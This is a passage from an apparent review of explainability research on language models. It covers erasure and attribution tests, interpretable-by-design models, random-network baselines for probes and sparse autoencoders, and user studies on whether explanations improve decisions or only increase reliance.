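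Erasure also has the same weakness as deletion scores. The shortened texts are unlike the training data, so the probability may fall because the English is broken rather than because evidence was removed. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues for tests whose altered texts resemble the training data.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the method of altering the text matters. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. Then they counted how often the kept tokens preserved the prediction better than a random set of the same size. When Llama-3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, the tokens ranked highest by attention beat 86% of random sets under deletion but only 43% under replacement.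 Most differences between the two methods were smaller, and switching methods changed the conclusion about attention in 5 of 28 combinations of model and task. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher score.

In deletion tests of attention and gradients, the chosen tokens did worse than random ones in 18 of 56 combinations. Six of the 18 were less than three percentage points below 50%, so they look more like chance than failure. Still, a deletion score without a random baseline can make an uninformative explanation look good, because removing almost anything harms the prediction.

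### When explanations disagree

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), Neely, Schouten and colleagues followed up their earlier finding that attribution methods agree only slightly with one another. They compared five methods, plus attention, on the small transformer DistilBERT and a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's.

On DistilBERT, Kendall's $\tau$ was below 0.3 for every pair of methods, except where one method was built on the other. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate a word's average effect on the output over all the orders in which words could be added, but $\tau$ between them was only 0.04 to 0.18. They are probably not both good approximations, though $\tau$ can exaggerate disagreement. For example, almost all the methods highlighted "technically" in one sentence, but the average $\tau$ was 0.01 because they ordered the other words differently.

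When the BiLSTM classified single texts, by contrast, the five methods agreed with one another at 0.44 to 0.97 but with attention at only 0.11 to 0.25. Attention did disagree with the other methods on the kind of model and task where Jain and Wallace had found low correlations. The others agree partly because some of them use similar calculations, but LIME, which uses no gradients, also agreed with them.

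Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using agreement between explanation methods as a test, since there may be no single ideal ranking of words for a method to recover. They recommended checking whether explanations match human intuition in each use, alongside other tests. The intuition check would measure plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against.

Researchers can also construct cases in which the right explanation is known. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, gave models passages that contradicted what they had learned in training. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it relied on memory. In other cases, two passages offer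 different false answers, and a good explanation should highlight the one the model used.

They tested four methods on five models of up to 7 billion parameters. Attention and integrated gradients, a widely used gradient method, were almost useless for telling whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's memory. When the two conflicted, knowing either method's five highest scores removed only about 9% of the uncertainty. Ablation, which replaces one token at a time, typically removed about 20% but was erratic. MechLight, which reads the attention of one head chosen for its effect on the answer, removed about 16%. Yet attention and integrated gradients had scored well on the standard faithfulness measures.

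Integrated gradients did much better on another task in the same study, locating the answer word within the passage, where it came close to MechLight and beat ablation. So even with known answers, a method's rank depends on the task. The known answers also cover only where a short answer came from, not how the model chose between its sources. Measures for the explanations that models write themselves have similar problems. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found that all the measures they tested often failed to beat a random baseline.

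### Models built to be interpretable

If post-hoc explanations are hard to verify, one could use models that don't need them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can follow directly. Rudin held that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would equal that model, and nobody would need the original.

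An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the outputs of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern using only those two factors.

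Rudin called it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. A model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped more, because it exposed errors in the data.

Rudin's argument is strong against using a simple model to stand in for a complex one, but it doesn't rule out narrower explanations. In the invented example above, it is true that deleting "not" lowers the probability of a negative label from 0.96 to 0.55, even though this leaves out most of what the classifier does. Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mainly from tables with meaningful columns, such as a person's age, which are a much more convenient starting point than individual words.

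Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, set out the reply from defenders of post-hoc explanation. Most companies lack the expertise to build a custom interpretable model, and prefer general-purpose models that already perform well. Models designed to be interpretable are also often only partly interpretable. Neural module networks, for example, answer a question by combining components with names such as "find" and "filter", but each component is an ordinary neural network and may not do what its name suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued more generally that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other.

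Madsen and colleagues were just as critical of post-hoc research, where people keep proposing ways to score inputs and others keep showing that these methods are unfaithful. They suggested keeping general-purpose architectures but training the models so that faithful explanations become possible. One way is to hide random words during training. The model learns to handle incomplete texts, so erasing words no longer gives it unfamiliar inputs, and a program can search for the words with the best erasure score. Researchers have done this with ordinary language models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2.

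The search is difficult because a review of 30 words has about a billion possible sets of highlights. The answer can also depend on which erasure score researchers choose to maximise, as the example of "dull" and "not" shows. Another version trains an explainer together with the model, but the explainer may learn to signal the label through the words it selects. Madsen and colleagues also considered models that explain themselves in writing, but they knew of no way to ensure that these explanations are faithful.

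Two years later, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied related ideas to the whole training of a language model, Steerling-8B, at the company Guide Labs. Their definition of faithfulness makes the graded notion precise. If an explanation predicts that an intervention will change a token's score by $\hat{\Delta}\ell$, and the actual change is $\Delta\ell$, then

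$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$$

for some stated tolerance $\xi$, and the intervention must be of a kind that the model met in training. Training with hidden words satisfies the latter condition for erasure. For explanations in terms of concepts, the model's last steps pass through a layer of labelled concepts, so that the score of a possible next token $y$ is

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

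where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts don't account for.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The performance penalty from the added structure stayed small and did not grow across a thousandfold range of computation. This is better evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in language models than Rudin had in 2018.

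The guarantee covers only the sum, which is exact by design, and not how the earlier layers determine which concepts are active. A concept's label may also be incomplete. A concept labeled "sports" might carry information about gender as well, and the formula would still correctly predict the effect of turning that concept down.

### Whether faithfulness is enough

Jacovi and Goldberg themselves soon argued that faithfulness is not sufficient. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* examines systems in which one network, the selector, picks words from a text and another, the predictor, labels the text from those words alone. Researchers had therefore accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation. But the selector might pass on commas for one label and full stops for another. In another example, a film review mentions Iran and ends with the writer "disappointed"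 that the film was so short. The selector could choose a label based on "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed", which would lead the predictor to the same label.

Such hidden signals are at least possible in practice. In the paper, a separate classifier trained only on the positions of the selected words correctly guessed the decisions of one system design on film reviews 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. This doesn't establish that the system's own predictor used the same signal.

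One could answer that these explanations are not faithful, because a reader takes the highlight to mean "the system decided because of what these words say", which is false. Shanklin and colleagues hold that one can judge faithfulness only after settling what the explanation claims, and stating that claim in full would expose the trick with the commas.

But a true claim can still be useless. A complete list of a model's parameters, for example, is accurate but explains nothing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives a less obvious example, in which one network describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from that description. The two networks could develop a code that allows accurate rebuilding but that no person can read.

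Whether faithfulness is necessary depends on how people use the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg's invented heatmap is false but helps users decide when to trust a model. A simple confidence score would do the same without misleading anyone about the model's reasons. In drug discovery, scientists can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it in the laboratory, so an unfaithful one leads to some wasted experiments.

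A rejected loan applicant has no such check. Lenders in the United States must give the "principal reasons" for a refusal, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for models too complex to read directly. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in their scores among factors such as credit history, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

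Shanklin and colleagues point out that these notices serve to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve. When factors interact, improving the one with the largest share may not win approval. The notice could then be accurate about the shares and still be bad advice.

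## Explanations that also appear in untrained networks

Basu and Chakraborty's comparisons with random sets of words showed that an erasure score means little without a baseline. Other researchers have used an untrained model as the baseline. Its parameters are random numbers, so it has learned nothing. If a method produces a convincing explanation for an untrained model, then a convincing explanation of the trained model is weak evidence that the model learned what the explanation describes.

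### Probes that learn the task themselves

Probes are especially open to this doubt because a powerful one may learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model built on BiLSTMs like those in the attention dispute. The probe took ELMo's vector for a word and had to choose the word's part of speech from 45 labels, such as singular noun or adjective.

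Their control task used the same vectors and the same 45 labels, but they gave each word in the vocabulary a label at random. "Film" might count as a preposition, and would then do so in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

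and argued that a good probe should score high on the real task and low on the control. Their results, in rounded percentages:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

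The large probes were 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one but had less than half its selectivity. They learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so their 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

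Hewitt and Liang also probed a BiLSTM with random weights that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on this network, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. Selectivity was 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe on ELMo relied less on recognising individual words. Accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech from context.

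The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still recommends control tasks and takes high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property. The random BiLSTM is a reason for caution, because its selectivity of 20.6 can't come from anything it learned and probably comes from the trained word vectors it takes as input.

The control task also assumes that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after its own probing method scored 74% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The doubt seems justified, since a vector that identifies a word contains all the information needed to look up the word's random label. A control task therefore measures how easily a probe can exploit word identity,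 which is narrower than how much the probe learns by itself.

More recent controls test for whichever shortcut the researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's chain-of-thought will work when patched into another run. Early activations work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position. To control for this, the paper trains other probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls on AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The average margin was 0.28 for a LLaMA model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

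### A neuron with three meanings

Researchers usually interpret a single neuron without training anything, by running many sentences through the model and looking for what the sentences that activate the neuron most have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for BERT, a transformer from 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, its top sentences described people pulling out documents, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have had a clear but misleading account of the neuron.

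Bolukbasi and colleagues showed two annotators the top ten sentences for each of 25 neurons, mixed with sets of ten random sentences, without telling them which were which. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons but only 14% of the random sets. The researchers also tested random directions, which weight all 768 neurons in BERT's last layer by random numbers, and both annotators found a pattern for 82% of these. A clear pattern is therefore no evidence that a neuron has a special role, because arbitrary mixtures of neurons produce one about as often.

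Bolukbasi and colleagues offered a mostly geometric explanation. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and to share a topic or form. Each collection of texts also occupies its own region, so the topic changes from one collection to the next. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections. Some associations between neurons and words did hold across collections. In 27% of the neuron-word pairs the paper examined, the word became steadily more or less frequent in the novels as the neuron's activation increased. About 6% of the pairs showed a trend in the same direction in both the novels and a set of Wikipedia passages. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every interpretation on several collections.

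### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers usually label SAE features the same way they label neurons, from the texts that activate them most. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They randomised all the weights in some versions, and in another they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token it read, so that "dull" had a different vector each time it occurred.

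For each SAE, a large LLaMA model wrote labels for 100 features. The same model then received texts with certain tokens marked and predicted from the label whether the feature was active on those tokens. On Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC was about the same for the trained and randomised versions at every layer tested. Only the control with inconsistent tokens scored near chance. The randomised versions of the smallest models scored lower, which fits Anthropic's earlier finding that such scores distinguish trained from random single-layer models.

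Features that are easy to label get high scores. If a feature is active only on the word "nature", a language model can label it correctly and predict almost perfectly when it will be active. Commenters in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, argued that such single-token features explain why the scores were so similar. One of them cited Anthropic's 2023 experiment, in which the SAE on the random model had many single-token features and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

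Heap and colleagues' own results support this reading. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things, but in randomised models it stayed low. They say that SAEs may still capture something in trained models that randomised models lack. The paper was first titled "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers", and its present title is more accurate because it places the fault in the metrics.

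They also suggest why a random network should look interpretable at all. Suppose that a token's vector is a sum of a few features out of many,

$$x = Dz + \text{noise}$$

where $z$ is a list of mostly zero coefficients and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. A random layer multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$, which gives $Wx = (WD)z + W\,\text{noise}$. The directions are now the columns of $WD$, but the coefficients $z$ are the same. Language supplies sparse coefficients from the start, because any given word is rare. In small simulations, random networks with nonlinear steps even seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects matters more in real transformers.

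*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found the same problem in GPT-2, where SAEs trained on a random model could also get high labelling scores. But when the researchers retrained the SAEs from different random starting points, the random model's features did not recur. Checking whether features recur can therefore reveal differences between trained and random models that are not visible in the labels. The test is demanding even for trained models, since Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only about 30% of features recurred between two SAEs trained on identical data.

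### Random parts in the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the experiment by using a trained language model, Gemma-2-2B in most runs, and making part of the SAE random. One variant had a fixed random dictionary of directions. In another, fixed random weights determined which texts activate each feature. In a third, training could adjust the dictionary, but every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

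They scored each variant on how much of the variation in the activations it reproduced, how well its single best feature identified a concept such as positive sentiment (guessing scores 0.50), and how cleanly it could edit a fact. A clean edit would move Paris from France to Japan in the model's answers while its people went on speaking French. For one type of SAE:

| SAE | Variation reproduced | Identifying a concept | Editing a fact |
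|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random dictionary | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random activation patterns | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary says that the random baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all three. The most successful one is also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a feature it has learned. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With a wholly random dictionary, the editing score fell to 0.55. Across three repetitions, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better at identifying concepts in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing in 20 of 30.

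When scored on identifying concepts, a random dictionary came within 0.03 of a trained one, perhaps because some of its 73,728 features will correlate with almost any concept by chance. In a separate test, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. Three of four SAE designs reproduced 71% of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the underlying directions. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a judgment of SAEs themselves.

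### The dead salmon and the statistics of explanation

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found small regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. A scan consists of thousands of measurements, and testing 10,000 of them separately at the usual 5% level will make about 500 look significant by chance. Many of their colleagues routinely skipped the correction for this, and the researchers left it out deliberately.

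*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) argues that explainability research has the same weakness in most of its methods. It collects cases in which researchers got plausible results from random networks using attribution maps, probes, SAEs, searches for circuits, and causal abstraction, which looks for a proposed algorithm inside a network. Its remedy begins with a significance test. One applies the method to the trained model, which gives a score $T$, and then to $B$ random versions, which give scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

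$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random models score at least as high as the trained one, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04.

Méloux and colleagues compared probes on BERT with probes on 100 versions of the model with random weights. When the probes had to recognise positive film reviews, every layer of the real BERT did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. When they had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The sentiment result may partly reflect a weak test, since the probes had only 1,000 sentences and BERT's later layers tended to score higher than the random versions. Still, anyone who compared these probes only with guessing would have greatly overestimated what BERT's layers contribute.

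Several incompatible explanations may fit a model equally well. Méloux and colleagues consider this the deeper problem, and a comparison with random networks cannot solve it. In their example, a small model copies its input, 0 or 1, into two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A common test of a circuit is to switch off everything outside it and check whether the output stays the same. A circuit containing only A passes this test, and so does one containing only B. Further interventions show that both nodes belong in the explanation. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the model output 1, which the circuit with only B fails to predict. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the circuit with only A. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

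They therefore propose to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to count errors. The best explanation $e$ is then the one that minimises

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D\big(q(\text{model}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

where $q$ is a question drawn from the stated set, $q(\text{model})$ is the true answer, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts and $D$ measures the difference. For a heatmap of a film review, one question would be how far the probability of "negative" falls when one deletes "dull". Researchers should report how large the remaining error is and how uncertain the estimate is. If several explanations do equally well, they should report all of them.

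The proposal resembles Shanklin and colleagues' conclusion that researchers have to settle what an explanation claims before they can judge it. Méloux and colleagues admit that researchers could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but the proposal would make that choice visible. They exempt exploratory work and studies of what people understand from the proposal. Someone who believes that a network runs one true algorithm can also accept it, since finding that algorithm would require evidence that rules out the others.

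### What a positive result has to beat

The comparison with the salmon is imperfect because a random network does receive its input. Nothing about the photographs reached the salmon's brain, so every response in it was noise. But when a random network processes a film review, "dull" and "gripping" produce different activations, so a probe that finds sentiment there has found real information. The only mistake is to report that the network learned it. Méloux and colleagues therefore say that the quantity of interest is how much higher the trained model scores than the random ones.

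Which random network to use as a baseline depends on the claim being tested. Earlier work had found that one can read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, and some took this as a sign that the model builds a map of the world. When Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment on a small Pythia model, its trained word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was far too large to be chance. So the model has learned some geography, but much of it is in the word vectors. Only a baseline that keeps those vectors and randomises the layers can show what the layers add, because a comparison with a fully random model would also attribute the vectors' contribution to the layers.

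Some methods pass such a test fairly well. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in the individual numbers of an activation vector. None of 175 features reached the threshold in randomised versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in a randomised Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between word vectors that survive the random layers. It used only one random version of each model, so $\hat p$ could not fall below 0.5 under the formula above, though the average scores were far apart (0.80 for the trained Qwen model and 0.61 for the random one).

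Claims about what further training changed need another baseline, the variation between repeated training runs. If an SAE feature behaves differently after a developer fine-tunes a model to be more polite, the same change might occur every time the fine-tuning is repeated, or only in that run. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites a study in which 146 features passed a strict significance test, but the strongest of them came first in only one of five repeated runs. According to the paper, no known recent study of reinforcement learning's effects on a model's internals compares them with the variation between repeated runs.

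A probe that beats the right baseline shows that training put the information in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test for use by changing the activations along the direction the probe found. This test also needs a baseline, such as a random change of the same size.

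## Whether explanations help the people who use them

Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, argue that research on explaining language models should start from the differences among the people who receive the explanations, whom they call stakeholders. A chemist, for example, can test an explanation in the laboratory, while a rejected loan applicant has to take it on trust. They complain that most surveys of the field list methods and overlook stakeholders. They count a set of word scores as an explanation only once someone communicates it in terms its audience understands.

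They distinguish four purposes:

| Purpose | Stakeholders | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Developers | The causes of particular errors, and knowledge of internal parts they could edit |
| Business | Companies, regulators, customers, professionals such as physicians | Reasons for one decision (customers and physicians), overall patterns (managers), tests that work on any model without access to its internals (regulators) |
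| Scientific | Researchers in fields such as psychology and neuroscience | General patterns in language and behaviour |
| Social | The public | Evidence that a system is fair and safe |

A scientist looking for new hypotheses may need only a correlation. In one study that Calderon and Reichart cite, researchers interpreted a model's representations of Facebook posts and identified boredom as a possible risk factor for suicidal thoughts. A controlled study can then test that hypothesis.

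### What researchers in different fields use

Calderon and Reichart retrieved 14,676 papers from the search engine Semantic Scholar to find out which methods each group uses. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 2,009 papers that propose, use or discuss a way of interpreting models that process text. They also used Gemini to label each paper's field and method. One of the two researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with over 90% of the labels for every property.

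The table shows the percentage of papers from 2023 and 2024 that used each of several common methods. It separates papers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language models, from papers in fields outside computer science, and papers that use large language models (LLMs) from those that do not.

| Method | NLP, no LLM | NLP, LLM | Outside, no LLM | Outside, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
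| LIME and SHAP | 6.3 | 3.3 | 17.5 | 4.3 |
| Other feature attribution | 37.4 | 19.4 | 41.9 | 24.3 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 10.6 | 15.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Explanations in words | 10.9 | 30.8 | 6.2 | 48.7 |

Mechanistic interpretability is rare outside NLP. Nearly half the papers from other fields that use LLMs rely on explanations that the model itself writes. Fields also differ in whether their papers explain single decisions or a model's general behaviour. In healthcare, 66.5% of papers explain single decisions, compared with 25% in neuroscience, where most papers use probes to compare a model's representations with brain activity.

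Calderon and Reichart take these differences as support for their claim that stakeholders have different needs, but the inference is weak because the data don't include stakeholders. Calderon and Reichart assume that most people who use NLP research are developers and that most people in other fields are not, but a paper in a medical journal reflects its authors' choices rather than patients'. They find the spread of written explanations "concerning" because researchers still dispute whether such explanations are faithful. They also suspect that many people outside NLP choose LIME and SHAP because the software is familiar and easy to use. If so, the trends partly show which methods were convenient, and researchers have to test the methods on people to learn which ones help.

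### Predicting what a model will do

One such test is Doshi-Velez and Kim's, in which people predict a model's output, right or wrong. The usual measure of simulatability is the improvement that explanations bring:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without them}$$

If people predict 63% of a model's outputs correctly without explanations and 67% with them, $\Delta$ is 4 percentage points.

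Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models classified extracts from film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000. In one version of the test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output for new ones. They then studied those 16 examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the "counterfactual" version, they saw an input with the model's output and predicted its output for an altered copy. Hase and Bansal chose the inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, since otherwise students could have done well by giving the true label.

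Across 2,166 predictions, the students' accuracy without explanations was about 63% for film reviews and 71% for tables. LIME raised it by 11 points for tables. For film reviews, the changes ranged from −2 to +4 points, and none was statistically significant. The only other significant gain, about 10 points in the counterfactual version, came from a method that shows a similar example from the training data. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, so about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation worked. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit for text.

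The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. These ratings did not predict whether a student would get the next answer right. An explanation that combined four methods was among the highest rated but did not clearly improve predictions.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, thought that predicting a model's output after seeing a few examples might be too hard a task to reveal partial understanding. They recruited 173 crowdworkers to study classifiers that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People label about 60% of these reviews correctly, while a classifier built on BERT gets 90% right, so the participants had few useful preconceptions. After guessing the classifier's label, participants had three minutes to edit the review to make the classifier less confident, without changing the experience it described.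 They could watch the classifier's confidence change as they typed. Explanations appeared with the 20 training reviews but not with the 10 test reviews.

None of the explanations significantly improved the guesses, but results on the editing task differed between methods. Participants who had trained without explanations reversed BERT's label on 12.4% of the test reviews. The figure was 7.7% after training with LIME and 13.6% with integrated gradients, neither of which differs significantly from 12.4%. Participants did best, reversing 31.6%, when the explanations came from a simple linear classifier that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT. These explanations showed the classifier's word weights and its 20 strongest words for each label.

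Recent studies apply the prediction test to explanations that language models write of their own behavior. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a variant of the question. For example, the original question might be whether all birds fly, and the variant whether some birds do. They report that GPT-4's explanations made people's predictions more accurate. Explanations also raised the accuracy of language models acting as judges, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted fairly well without them. The size of the gains depended strongly on how the questions were varied.

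Explanations do not always have this benefit, however. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used more open-ended prompts, on which models had behaved oddly or made mistakes. Explanations written by two Qwen models did not help five other models predict what the Qwen models would do if the prompt changed. Explanations from specially trained versions of the Qwen models improved the weaker predictors' accuracy but reduced that of the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

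### Better decisions or more reliance

Most people who consult a language model care more about getting the right answer than about predicting what the model will do. An explanation helps them if it makes them accept right answers more often or wrong ones less often. But if it makes them accept both more often, it has only increased their reliance on the model.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to make 20 decisions each, about whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation by the same model. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the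 groups (p = 0.44), but people who read neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction (p = 0.03). In an unplanned analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, which would explain why accuracy did not detectably improve.

This agrees with a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that older kinds of explanation, such as feature scores, often do not improve decisions more than showing the prediction alone. Explanations also increase reliance when people have good reason to distrust the model. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew they had a crucial piece of information that the AI lacked. They still agreed with the AI in 81 to 82% of cases when they saw its reasoning, compared with 77.3% when they did not.

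Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report a similar danger, though their figures are more favourable to explanations than their abstract is. They split 125 people into five groups of 25 and gave them difficult problems from an entrance examination for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each other group also saw either the model's full chain-of-thought (CoT), a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. DeepSeek V3, a different model, wrote the arguments.

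| What participants saw | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| CoT | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Summary of CoT | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues claim in their abstract that CoT makes people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only two-sided arguments improve their judgement. In their table, however, CoT raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Only the one-sided argument raised both. Two-sided arguments produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the improvement over seeing the answer alone is about seven judgements. They give no significance tests for these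 comparisons. The study suggests that the kind of explanation matters, but it is too small to rank the kinds.

Letting people check an AI system's answers against evidence may prevent misplaced trust more reliably. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the system got wrong. Participants could click to open two documents next to each verdict, then either accept the verdict or say that it needed more research. They accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and whether they saw a written explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.16). However, participants with an explanation opened all the evidence only 55 to 57% of the time, compared with 83% for those without one.

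Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when evidence is readily available. That seems right for their setting, where the documents were relevant and on the same screen. They note that people follow external links to evidence only 10 to 28% of the time. An explanation that discourages checking could do more harm when the evidence is behind such links.

Reported trust in a system is a poor substitute for observing what people do with it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links each claim in a model's answer about scientific papers to its evidence. Among 26 participants, the interface lowered reported trust by 0.44 standard deviations but did not detectably change how much they relied on the model.

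### Reading a model as if it were a person

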